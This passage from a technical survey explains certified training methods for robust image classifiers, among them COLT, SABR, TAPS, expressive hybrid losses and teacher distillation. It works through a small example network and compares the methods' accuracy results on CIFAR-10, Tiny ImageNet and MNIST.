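Searching the region means choosing values for the zonotope's shared variables, which have simple limits like those on pixels.

The loss at stage j, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out in full, is

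κ · [attack loss in region j + ρ · (sum of |l|·u over the next layer's unstable neurons)] + (1 − κ) · [attack loss in region j − 1]

plus a penalty on the size of the weights. At the start of each stage, κ rises from 0 to 1, so the attack moves gradually from one region to the next. The term with ρ discourages unstable neurons. For each one, the ReLU and the upper line of its relaxation enclose a triangle with area |l|·u/2, and a smaller triangle makes the relaxation more accurate. In the example network, the neuron with input between −1 and 1 adds 1 to the sum, and the other adds nothing. COLT's main settings are ρ and the perturbation radius used in training, and both take a different value at every stage.

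On the example network, stage 0 is ordinary PGD training, which can miss the worst case. At the next stage, the attack searches the zonotope from the DiffAI example, where the margin is 1.75 − 0.5e₁ − 0.75e₂. The margin is linear, so an attack with enough steps reaches e₁ = e₂ = 1 from any starting point. There the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, which is the true worst case. In a deeper network, the attack can still fail because more ReLUs follow the attacked layer. The zonotope can also contain hidden values that no input produces. COLT's loss can therefore be lower or higher than the worst-case loss.

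Step 4 can't change the frozen layers. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), who introduced TAPS in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, argue that COLT never trains its early layers to give precise bounds and only trains the later layers to withstand the imprecision. The penalty on unstable neurons does make the bounds more precise, but apparently not by much, given COLT's very low tightness in the earlier study of propagation tightness by Mao and colleagues. Interval bounds are useless for certifying such a network, so Balunović and Vechev needed an exact and very slow verifier.

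Fan and Li tested how much attacking each additional layer helps in their own method, AdvIBP, which already had competitive certified accuracy with attacks on the image alone. Attacks on hidden layers improved it further, mostly in the first two layers. They also noticed that strong attacks inside a loose region were easy to find and lay far from its boundary. Lowering the loss at such points doesn't necessarily shrink the region. AdvIBP has a bound loss to do that, so these gains may not carry over to COLT.

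### SABR

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, leave the network whole and shrink the region. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), has one controlling parameter, the box ratio λ, between 0 and 1. One update works like this:

1. Set the box radius to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD within S(x, ε) to find an input with a high loss. Müller and colleagues use eight steps.
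3. Clip that input so that each coordinate is within ε − τ of x. A box of radius τ around it then fits inside S(x, ε).
4. Use IBP to compute margin bounds for this small box.
5. Compute cross-entropy from these bounds and update the weights.

With λ = 1 the box is the whole region, so SABR is the same as IBP training. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a point and SABR becomes PGD training.

With λ = 0.25 in the example network, if the attack ends at x = 1, step 3 moves the centre to 0.75 and the box is [0.5, 1]. On this box, h₁ lies in [1.5, 2] and h₂ in [0.5, 1], so the margin bound is 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 × 1 = 0. If the attack fails and ends at x = −1, the box is [−1, −0.5]. On this box, h₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and h₂ is always 0, so the margin bound is 1.5.

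| Quantity | Inputs covered | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR after a failed attack | −1 to −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Worst-case loss | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| SABR after a successful attack | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| IBP | −1 to 1 | −1.5 | 1.701 |

After a successful attack, the margin bound is 0.5 − 2λ, which equals the true minimum at λ = 0 and IBP's bound at λ = 1. A larger box gives some protection against a failed attack, but in this network SABR's loss after the failed attack is below the worst-case loss for every λ below two thirds.

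The position of the box matters a great deal. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with λ = 0.05, changing one part of the method at a time. They measured accuracy on the first 1,000 test images.

| Version of SABR | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Box in a random position | 84.1% | 28.3% |
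| Box placed with FGSM instead of PGD | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Box allowed to stick out of S(x, ε) | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Certified accuracy drops by more than half when no attack is used to place the box. Even the weak FGSM attack restores most of the lost accuracy. Letting the box extend beyond the input region makes a difference of only nine images, which could easily be chance. The last row is another example of the paradox of certified training, since a tighter bound on the same small box gives a worse network.

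In SABR networks trained with λ from 0.0125 to 1, natural and adversarial accuracy rose as λ fell. Certified accuracy measured with interval bounds fell quickly as λ decreased, although SABR trains on interval bounds. With a complete verifier, certified accuracy rose at first and fell only when λ became so small that the networks were too hard to verify. At λ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference.

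SABR's best λ on CIFAR-10 was 0.1 at 2/255 but 0.7 at 8/255, where networks need more of IBP's regularisation for their robustness to be provable. SABR also improves less on IBP at the larger radius. Under the same complete verifier, both methods reached 35.3% certified accuracy, and SABR's natural accuracy was three points higher.

### Why small boxes loosen less, and ReLU shrinking

Halving the width of an input box often shrinks the interval bounds by much more than half. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred at −1 with radius 4, its output interval is [0, 3]. Halving the radius to 2 gives [0, 1], which is a third as wide. At radius 1 or less, the ReLU always outputs 0.

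Müller and colleagues prove that this holds on average if, at every distance from zero, negative centres are more common than positive ones. Networks trained with bounds roughly meet this condition because most of their neurons are off (74% with IBP and 64% with SABR, for unperturbed images). The effect compounds from layer to layer. In networks trained with IBP or SABR, the measured loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box. In a PGD-trained network, it grew only slightly faster than linearly, probably because so many neurons were already unstable.

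Smaller boxes therefore put much less pressure on training to keep bounds tight. At 2/255, 1.2% of neurons were unstable over the whole region with IBP, 3.7% with SABR and 65.5% with PGD. SABR also kept almost as many neurons active as PGD training. Its updates conflict less with ordinary learning than IBP's do, as the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the natural loss was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP.

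SABR can also use ReLU shrinking during training, which replaces the output interval [0, u] of an unstable neuron with input bounds l and u by [0, c·u], where c is less than 1. Stable neurons keep their ordinary intervals. In the example network, λ = 0.75 and an attack at x = 1 give the box [−0.5, 1], so h₁ lies in [0.5, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The margin bound is 1.5 + 0.5 − 3 = −1. With c = 0.8, the upper limit for h₂ falls to 0.8 and the bound rises to −0.4, which cuts the loss from 1.313 to 0.913. However, h₂ equals 1 at x = 1, so the shrunken interval excludes a value that an allowed input produces. Müller and colleagues used shrinking for only one of their main results, CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with c = 0.8.

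### Sound losses and sound certificates

A training loss is sound if it is never lower than the worst-case loss. IBP's bound loss is sound, but the losses of COLT, SABR and TAPS are not. A low SABR loss therefore does not prove that the network's worst-case loss is low.

SABR's loss can be misleading. Lowering the example network's constant to 0.5 lets an attacker fool it at x = 1. After a failed attack, SABR still bounds only the inputs from −1 to −0.5, where the margin is at least 0.5. Its loss is 0.474, and if the loss were sound, any value below 0.693 would guarantee a correct answer.

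A certificate is sound if it holds for every input in S(x, ε), regardless of how the network was trained. After training, a verifier checks the fixed network over the original region from −1 to 1 instead of SABR's small box. A complete verifier can split the region at x = 0. With the constant at 0.5, the lowest margins in the two halves are 0.5 and −0.5, so the verifier finds the counterexample and does not certify the network. With the original constant, both margins are positive, so the verifier certifies the network even if every attack during training failed.

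Networks trained with IBP, like those from hybrid training, need a separate proof after training, because certified accuracy is measured on test images, which play no part in the training loss. Interval bounds usually suffice for an IBP-trained network, but a network trained with SABR or TAPS often needs a complete verifier.

Training seems to benefit more from a loss that is close to the worst case on average than from one that never falls below it. Müller and colleagues compared SABR's margin estimates with exact minimum margins for 100 MNIST images on small networks. The estimates were often too optimistic, but they were generally closer to the exact values than IBP bounds or the estimates from a PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts per class.

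### TAPS

SABR still sends its box through every layer, so the bounds keep growing with depth. TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) stops the interval bounds partway and uses an attack for the remaining layers:

1. Split the network into a first part and a second part.
2. Pass the whole of S(x, ε) through the first part with IBP. This gives an interval for each neuron at the split.
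3. For each rival class, run a separate PGD attack inside these intervals to find the lowest margin that the second part can produce.
4. Compute cross-entropy from these margins. This is the TAPS loss.
5. Multiply it by the ordinary IBP loss and update both parts of the network.

The errors of the two halves of TAPS tend to cancel, because IBP underestimates margins and a PGD attack that misses the worst case overestimates them. Mao and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values on MNIST. TAPS had a smaller average error than IBP, PGD or SABR, and its errors varied less.

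The number of ReLU layers in the second part controls how TAPS behaves. If there are none, TAPS is identical to IBP. This happens in the example network when the split comes after the hidden layer. Only a linear layer follows, so the attack finds the same combination that IBP uses, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and the margin is again −1.5. COLT got 0.5 at the same layer because its zonotope preserves the relationship between h₁ and h₂.

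If the split comes before the ReLUs instead, the attack searches x + 1 between 0 and 2 and x between −1 and 1 independently. It again finds −1.5 if the second value starts above zero, but if that value starts below zero, the attack gets no gradient from the second ReLU and stops at 1.5.

The separate attacks in step 3 can find misclassified points that a single attack on all the classes misses. Suppose there are two rival classes and three reachable points, with margins (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, 5) and (5, −0.1). A single attack returns the first point because it has the highest cross-entropy, 1.033, even though the network classifies it correctly. The network misclassifies the other two, but their cross-entropy is only 0.748. Separate attacks find a margin of −0.1 for each class, which gives a combined loss of 1.166. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, separate attacks raised certified accuracy by 0.1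 to 0.3 percentage points with three or six ReLU layers in the second part. With one ReLU layer, training with a single attack collapsed to 31.47% natural accuracy.

Training both parts together requires a gradient link, which Mao and colleagues call a gradient connector. The attack returns a value z for each neuron at the split, but the first part of the network controls only the ends of the interval, l and u. Training therefore needs a rule for how much z should move when l or u moves. The obvious rule is to pass the gradient to l if z equals l, to u if z equals u, and otherwise to neither. Attacks often end inside the interval, however, and the first part would then learn nothing from them. TAPS instead multiplies the gradient for l by

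max(0, 1 − (z − l)/(c·(u − l)))

and treats u in the same way, measuring from the other end. With c = 0.5, the default, the factor falls from 1 at the end of the interval to 0 at its midpoint. For an interval [0, 2] and z = 0.4, the factor is 0.6 for l and 0 for u. Mao and colleagues tried other values of c and found that 0.5 gave the highest accuracy on the attacked hidden values. COLT has no such link, which is why it has to freeze its early layers.

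The IBP loss in step 5 keeps the network verifiable. Mao and colleagues weight the gradient so that the TAPS part normally counts five times as much as the IBP part. On MNIST at 0.3, this gave 93.62% certified accuracy. Training on the TAPS loss alone apparently produced a network that was robust but nearly impossible to verify. It had 94.50% adversarial accuracy but only 17.50% certified accuracy, on the part of the test set that the verifier could process in two days.

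The ablation of the split on CIFAR-10 shows how the best setting depends on the radius. "Complete" and "intervals" refer to the verifier.

| ReLU layers in second part | Natural, 2/255 | Certified (complete), 2/255 | Certified (intervals), 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified (complete), 8/255 | Certified (intervals), 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IBP) | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% | 34.26% |
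| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% | 32.92% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 47.28% | 33.12% | 28.94% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% | 29.14% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 50.19% | 34.35% | 29.14% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% | 28.83% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% | 29.97% |

At 2/255, using the attack on more of the network's layers in TAPS raises natural accuracy by up to eight points and certified accuracy, as measured by a complete verifier, by up to five. With interval bounds alone, the network's certified accuracy would look very poor.

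At 8/255, having one ReLU layer in the second part works best, but it beats IBP by only half a point. Mao and colleagues found a sign that training itself was failing with larger second parts. Each network should do better than the others on attacks for the split it was trained with, but at 8/255 the network trained with one ReLU layer in the second part did best on the attacks for every split.

The certified accuracy of TAPS depends much less on the number of attack steps than on where the network is split. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3, using twenty attack steps instead of one raised certified accuracy only from 93.36% to 93.62%.

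### STAPS

SABR and TAPS reduce IBP's regularisation in different places. Because interval bounds grow with depth even from a small box, SABR has to compromise between regularising the early layers too little and the later ones too much. TAPS relieves only the later layers. STAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in the same paper, combines the two:

1. Attack the image and choose a small box, as in SABR.
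2. Pass that box through the first part of the network with IBP.
3. Run a separate attack for each rival class on the second part, as in TAPS.
4. Multiply the resulting loss by the SABR loss and update the whole network.

STAPS has two parameters, the box ratio and the position of the split. Mao and colleagues reused SABR's ratios of 0.1 and 0.7 for the two CIFAR-10 radii and placed the split so that the attack handled one ReLU layer. On Tiny ImageNet, using the attack for a second ReLU layer raised certified accuracy from 22.04% to 22.16% and made training take two and a half times as long. In the example network, if the split comes after the hidden layer, STAPS gives the same loss as SABR for the same reason that TAPS gives the same loss as IBP.

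STAPS certified more images than both SABR and TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, but fewer than both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These results are more mixed than Mao and colleagues' claim that STAPS improves certified accuracy in almost all settings. The two gains were at small radii, where IBP's regularisation does the most harm. At 8/255, STAPS may remove regularisation that is needed to make the network's robustness provable.

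## Hybrid training by weighting attack and bound losses

SABR and TAPS use an attack in one place and interval bounds in another. A simpler option is to run both on the whole network and the whole input region, then combine the results. Methods that do this differ in whether they combine gradients, margins, losses or logarithms of losses. Two methods from 2026 also use a second, adversarially trained network as a teacher.

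### AdvIBP

Fan and Li treat the attack loss and the bound loss as two objectives and try to lower both at every step. Their method, AdvIBP, computes the attack loss with randomly started FGSM and the bound loss with IBP.

Adding the two losses with fixed weights can go wrong when their gradients conflict. Suppose a network has two weights, the attack loss has gradient (1, 0) and the bound loss has gradient (−2, 1). Training moves the weights against the gradient. The sum is (−1, 1), and a step against it raises the attack loss. AdvIBP therefore checks the angle between the gradients first:

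1. If they agree, meaning that their dot product is positive, AdvIBP uses the direction that bisects the angle between them. It projects both gradients onto this direction and averages the results.
2. If they conflict, AdvIBP gives one loss priority. It takes that loss's gradient and removes the part that would raise the other loss.

In the conflicting case above, prioritizing the attack loss gives the vector (0.2, 0.4). A small step in the opposite direction lowers the attack loss and leaves the bound loss almost unchanged. Prioritizing the bound loss gives (0, 1), and a small step opposite to that vector lowers the bound loss and leaves the attack loss almost unchanged.

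In the example network, the gradients agree. Suppose again that training changes only the output weights of h₁ and h₂. IBP alone raises only the weight of h₂. Training on an attack that reaches x = 1 raises the weight of h₁ twice as fast as that of h₂. The bisecting direction raises the weight of h₁ by 0.62 for every 1 it adds to the weight of h₂, and this useful increase in the weight of h₁ comes entirely from the attack.

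When the gradients conflict, which loss gets priority depends on how good the attack was. Fan and Li measure this with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much more the loss could rise if the attack moved elsewhere in S(x, ε), assuming the loss is linear. A value of 0 means that no such move would help. The attack loss gets priority if the value is below a threshold, which falls to zero after ramp-up. Training therefore tends to favour the attack loss early on, when interval bounds are very loose, and the bound loss later. However, FOSC is only a local measure, and the failed attack that ends at x = −1 in the example network still gets the best possible value, 0.

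Each batch of images gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradients. If AdvIBP computed the weights for the two gradients from the same batch, the errors in the weights and the gradients would be correlated. This would bias the update, because the mean of a product of correlated quantities differs from the product of their means. Fan and Li avoid this by computing the weights from moment estimates, which are running averages of earlier gradients and their lengths and exclude the current batch.

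They also prove a convergence result for when the gradients agree, assuming a smooth loss and a sufficiently accurate attack. They concede that the bound loss may not converge when the gradients conflict, but report that training was stable in practice.

The next table gives their results for the largest network they tested. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy, measured here with interval bounds.

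| Training method | Verified error, MNIST at 0.3 | Verified error, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss + bound loss, equal fixed weights | 12.09% | 73.78% |
| AdvIBP | 8.23% | 66.57% |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.68% | 66.94% |
| AdvCROWN-IBP | 6.60% | not reported |

The headline MNIST result of 6.60% comes from AdvCROWN-IBP, a variant that takes its bound loss from CROWN-IBP. It beats CROWN-IBP by only eight test images out of 10,000, and plain AdvIBP does worse than CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AdvIBP leads CROWN-IBP by 0.37 points. At 2/255 it does much worse, with a verified error of 51.66% against 46.03% for CROWN-IBP, though CROWN-IBP was evaluated with a tighter verifier there.

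AdvIBP's gain over CROWN-IBP is clearer under attack. At 8/255, the error under 200-step PGD was 61.66% for AdvIBP and 65.42% for CROWN-IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, the errors were 3.17% and 5.85%, respectively.

AdvIBP beats fixed weights by a wide margin in the table, but Fan and Li tested only one fixed setting, with both weights set to 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adaptive weighting is better than well-chosen fixed weights.

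### IBP-R

IBP-R, from *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, doesn't use a bound loss at all. It uses interval bounds only to make the trained network easier to verify. Its loss is

attack loss + λ · (sum of |l|·u over all unstable neurons)

IBP-R applies its penalty to every hidden layer at once and trains the whole network together, whereas COLT applies a similar penalty to one layer at a time. For a target radius of 2/255, IBP-R uses a radius of 4.2/255 for both the attack and the penalty.

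In the example network, the unstable neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so the penalty is λ and the total loss after a successful attack is 0.474 + λ. The penalty doesn't depend on the class scores, so it would stay the same if the output weight of h₂ changed from −3 to −1.4, even though IBP could then certify the network. IBP-R rewards having fewer and less uncertain unstable neurons, which leaves a complete verifier with less splitting to do.

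The tightness measurements showed that IBP-R does well at 2/255 but not at 8/255, and the best published results follow the same pattern. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists these results for each method. On CIFAR-10, IBP-R certifies 62.03% of images at 2/255, compared with 56.18% for IBP, but at 8/255 it certifies 27.55%, compared with 34.97% for IBP. IBP-R may have trouble at large radii because increasing λ strengthens the penalty but never turns the loss into IBP's bound loss.

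### Losses that range from attack to bound

De Palma and colleagues argue that a good hybrid loss should be able to move all the way from the attack loss to the bound loss by changing one number. They call such a loss expressive. With the number written as α, between 0 and 1, an expressive loss must meet four conditions:

- At α = 0 it equals the attack loss.
- At α = 1 it equals the bound loss.
- In between, it never leaves the range between those two losses.
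- It increases continuously as α increases.

SABR qualifies, with its box ratio as α. De Palma and colleagues add three simpler losses, all of which use interval bounds:

- CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins and then computes the loss: L((1 − α) · attack margins + α · IBP margins).
- MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") mixes the losses: (1 − α) · attack loss + α · bound loss.
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to (attack loss)^(1−α) · (bound loss)^α.

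Earlier methods used similar formulas. CROWN-IBP also mixes margins, but both are bounds. Gowal and colleagues mixed the bound loss with the natural loss instead of the attack loss, and changed the weight during training. De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training and tune it for each dataset and radius.

In the example network, a successful attack finds a margin of 0.5 and IBP gives −1.5. With α = 0.1, the calculations are:

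- CC-IBP: the mixed margin is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.3, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.3)) = 0.554.
- MTL-IBP: 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 1.701 = 0.597.
- Exp-IBP: 0.474^0.9 × 1.701^0.1 = 0.539.

The next table shows how the weight moves each loss from one end to the other.

| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack loss) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.597 | 0.539 |
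| 0.5 | 0.974 | 1.088 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 1.541 | 1.579 | 1.497 |
| 1 (bound loss) | 1.701 | 1.701 | 1.701 |

The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins. CC-IBP computes the loss at a weighted average of the attack and bound margins, whereas MTL-IBP computes the loss at each and averages the two losses with the same weights. This average lies on the straight line between two points on the loss curve, and on a convex curve that line never passes below the curve.

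MTL-IBP uses a weighted arithmetic mean of the attack and bound losses, while Exp-IBP uses their geometric mean with the same weights. The MTL-IBP loss is therefore never below the Exp-IBP loss, because the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean.

Neither CC-IBP nor Exp-IBP always gives the lower loss. Exp-IBP gives the lower loss in the table, but with two rival classes whose margins are −1 and 1 under attack, and interval bounds of −1 on both margins, CC-IBP gives 1.551 and Exp-IBP gives 1.619 at α = 0.5.

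These differences matter most when the attack comes nowhere near succeeding. If the attack margin is 10 and the IBP margin is −1.5, then at α = 0.1 the loss is about 0.0001 with CC-IBP and Exp-IBP but 0.170 with MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP therefore still trains the network to tighten its bounds on such an image, while the image has almost no effect on training with CC-IBP or Exp-IBP. De Palma and colleagues make the same point about CC-IBP in their analysis of the formulas.

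None of the three losses is sound for every α. If the attack on the example network misses the worst case and finds a margin of 1.5, the training loss reaches the worst-case loss of 0.474 only when α is at least 0.18 for MTL-IBP, 0.33 for CC-IBP and 0.40 for Exp-IBP.

### Choosing the weight

De Palma and colleagues varied the weight α on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. Natural accuracy fell steadily as α rose. The share of images IBP could certify generally rose, except for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Certified accuracy with a complete verifier sometimes rose, then fell, so the best α depends on the verifier as well as the radius.

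They settled on the following values of α:

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ImageNet64 is a version of the large ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

Like SABR's box ratio, the best weight is much larger at 8/255 than at 2/255. A tiny weight is enough at small radii, partly because interval bounds can be very loose. A bound loss of 100 adds 0.4 to the MTL-IBP loss even at α = 0.004. Such a large bound loss affects Exp-IBP much less, since 100 to the power of 0.095 is only 1.55. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for a similar effect, and at 2/255 its accuracy was extremely sensitive to the exact α.

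For the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues computed the bounds at that radius but let the attack use a radius of 4.2/255. They did this to give the attack more influence, much as SABR does with ReLU shrinking. An attack outside S(x, ε) can cause a loss above the worst-case loss, so the first expressivity condition no longer strictly holds.

Designers of hybrid losses had usually assumed that a loss closer to the worst case would produce a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained on the rest with five values of α at each radius. They then ran branch and bound on 100 of the held-out images, for 15 seconds per margin, to get a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss. They chose the network with the lowest sum of this bound and the natural loss as the best.

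The best network was often not the one whose training loss most accurately estimated the worst-case loss. On average, its training loss was above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is more convincing because the branch-and-bound loss is at least as high as the worst-case loss, so a training loss above it on average must be too high. The success of SABR and TAPS therefore can't be fully explained by how accurately their losses estimate the worst-case loss.

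### Does the form of the loss matter?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified accuracies of CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP differ by less than half a point. At 2/255, they range from 61.65% for Exp-IBP to 63.78% for CC-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, all three certify about 26%, four points more than the best earlier result. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet64, it performed about as well as their own losses, so much of the apparent progress came from more careful tuning.

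The comparison with Fan and Li also shows how much the rest of the training procedure matters. Their fixed-weight baseline uses the same mixture of losses as MTL-IBP at α = 0.5, apart from a constant factor. It certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with interval bounds, while MTL-IBP certified 34.61%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the gap to the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues, and to the baseline's resemblance to COLT.

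They conclude that expressivity is what matters. De Palma (2026) gives this only partial support in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which compares four methods trained with the same code. On Tiny ImageNet, IBP-R certified 25.95% of the images, and CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR certified between 26.37% and 26.46%. The difference is within the margin of error, even though IBP-R isn't expressive. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R was more than two points behind all three. A loss that can reach the full bound loss seems to help more as the radius grows.

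### Distilling a robust teacher's features

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, partly to imitate another, the teacher. It can use the higher accuracy of adversarially trained networks without giving up certificates. Both networks here have the same CNN7 architecture, although distillation was originally meant to compress a large network into a small one.

De Palma adds distillation to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The teacher supplies a target for the student's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Training works like this:

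1. Train the teacher with ten-step PGD, then freeze it.
2. Run the teacher on the unperturbed image to get its features t₁, t₂ and so on.
3. Attack the student and compute its features at the attacked image. Also compute an interval for each feature with IBP.
4. Mix each end of the interval with the attacked feature, using the same α as CC-IBP. This gives a narrower interval from low to high.
5. Minimise the following loss, where w is the number of features:

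CC-IBP loss + (5/w) · sum over features of max[(low − t)², (high − t)²]

The added term measures the distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end of the interval. At α = 0 it uses only the attacked features, and at α = 1 it is an upper bound on the distance any allowed perturbation can cause.

Suppose the example network is its own teacher. At x = 0 its features are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. An attack that reaches x = 1 changes them to 2 and 1, and the IBP intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1]. With α = 0.1, the narrower intervals are [1.8, 2] and [0.9, 1]. The farther end of each is 1 away from the teacher's feature, so the sum is 2. The student can lower this sum by keeping its features close to the teacher's when an attacker changes the image.

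De Palma trained each version six times. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Dataset and radius | Natural, CC-IBP | Natural, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

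Natural accuracy rose by one to two and a half points, and certified accuracy by about a point or less. At 8/255, the change in certified accuracy was well within the margin of error. Distillation also raised the natural accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. Of these, only MTL-IBP had a statistically clear gain in certified accuracy. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improved clearly on any measure.

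On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% with the student and 1.2% with the teacher, so the student doesn't inherit its certified robustness from the teacher. The student's natural accuracy is lower, at 81.55% against the teacher's 88.23%. De Palma also tried teachers trained without attacks, and they were less helpful.

### Distilling a robust teacher's predictions

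Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, take only the teacher's class probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at x ‖ student's probabilities at x′) + α · bound loss

Here x′ is an image that PGD has perturbed to fool the student. AD-CERT's formula differs from MTL-IBP's only in the first term, which resembles the divergence in TRADES but compares the network with a frozen teacher instead of with itself. The correct label appears only in the bound loss.

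If the example network is again its own teacher and the attack reaches x = 1, the divergence is 0.243, as with TRADES. With α = 0.1, the total loss is 0.9 × 0.243 + 0.1 × 1.701 = 0.389. This is below the worst-case loss of 0.474 even though the attack succeeded. AD-CERT also isn't expressive in the strict sense, because at α = 0 it doesn't equal the attack loss.

Melis and colleagues show that the divergence has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, but the divergence is lowest when the student's margin under attack equals the teacher's margin on the clean image, which is 2.5 in the example. They suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

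They also tested distillation without any bounds, and found that robustness evidently doesn't transfer through clean images alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained teacher had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a student trained to match its predictions on clean images had only 30.72%. A student trained on attacked images to match the teacher's predictions on the clean versions reached 73.62%. At 8/255, the teacher had 42.48%, the student trained on clean images had 0.52%, and the student trained on attacked images had 41.64%.

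With the bound loss included, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compare on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST it certifies 98.53% of test images at 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3, one and three images more than the best earlier results. The next table compares the certified accuracy of AD-CERT and CC-Dist, first using the published CC-Dist figures and then using new runs of both methods with the same code, teacher and settings.

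| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, main result | CC-Dist, published | AD-CERT, shared setup | CC-Dist, shared setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 64.60% | 65.20% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 35.52% | 35.60% | 34.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 27.88% | 27.68% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT gains 0.3 to 0.5 points over the published figures, but its natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower in all three cases. Its lead is uncertain because the tables do not show how much results vary across runs, and AD-CERT's own results differ by up to half a point between the two sets.

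The gap is much larger in the shared setup, at up to 5.4 points, but mostly because CC-Dist does worse than in its original publication. Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist regularises the network too strongly, since interval bounds enter its loss twice. But in their own results at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist had higher natural and AutoAttack accuracy than AD-CERT and only its certified accuracy was lower, which is more typical of a network with too little regularisation to be easy to verify.

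### Added cost and the fairness of the baselines

Training a student with AD-CERT takes about as much computation as PGD and IBP training combined, plus one forward pass through the teacher for each batch. CC-Dist also needs a forward pass through the teacher, but it reuses attacked features and interval bounds that CC-IBP already requires. Both methods need a trained teacher first. De Palma trained teachers with ten-step PGD for 30 passes over the data, or 100 on Tiny ImageNet, and students for between 80 and 260. He also trained several candidate teachers and kept the one that produced the best student, so the total computation is more than that of training one teacher and one student.

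This search gave CC-Dist an advantage that CC-IBP didn't have, and De Palma chose settings using the evaluation images, as is common in certified training. CC-IBP was otherwise a strong baseline. It used the same code with the distillation term switched off, and on CIFAR-10 both methods used the α from the earlier work on expressive losses. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet64, De Palma searched for a better α for CC-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet he used a larger α for CC-Dist than for CC-IBP, but with CC-IBP's α, CC-Dist still reached 44.08% natural and 27.40% certified accuracy.

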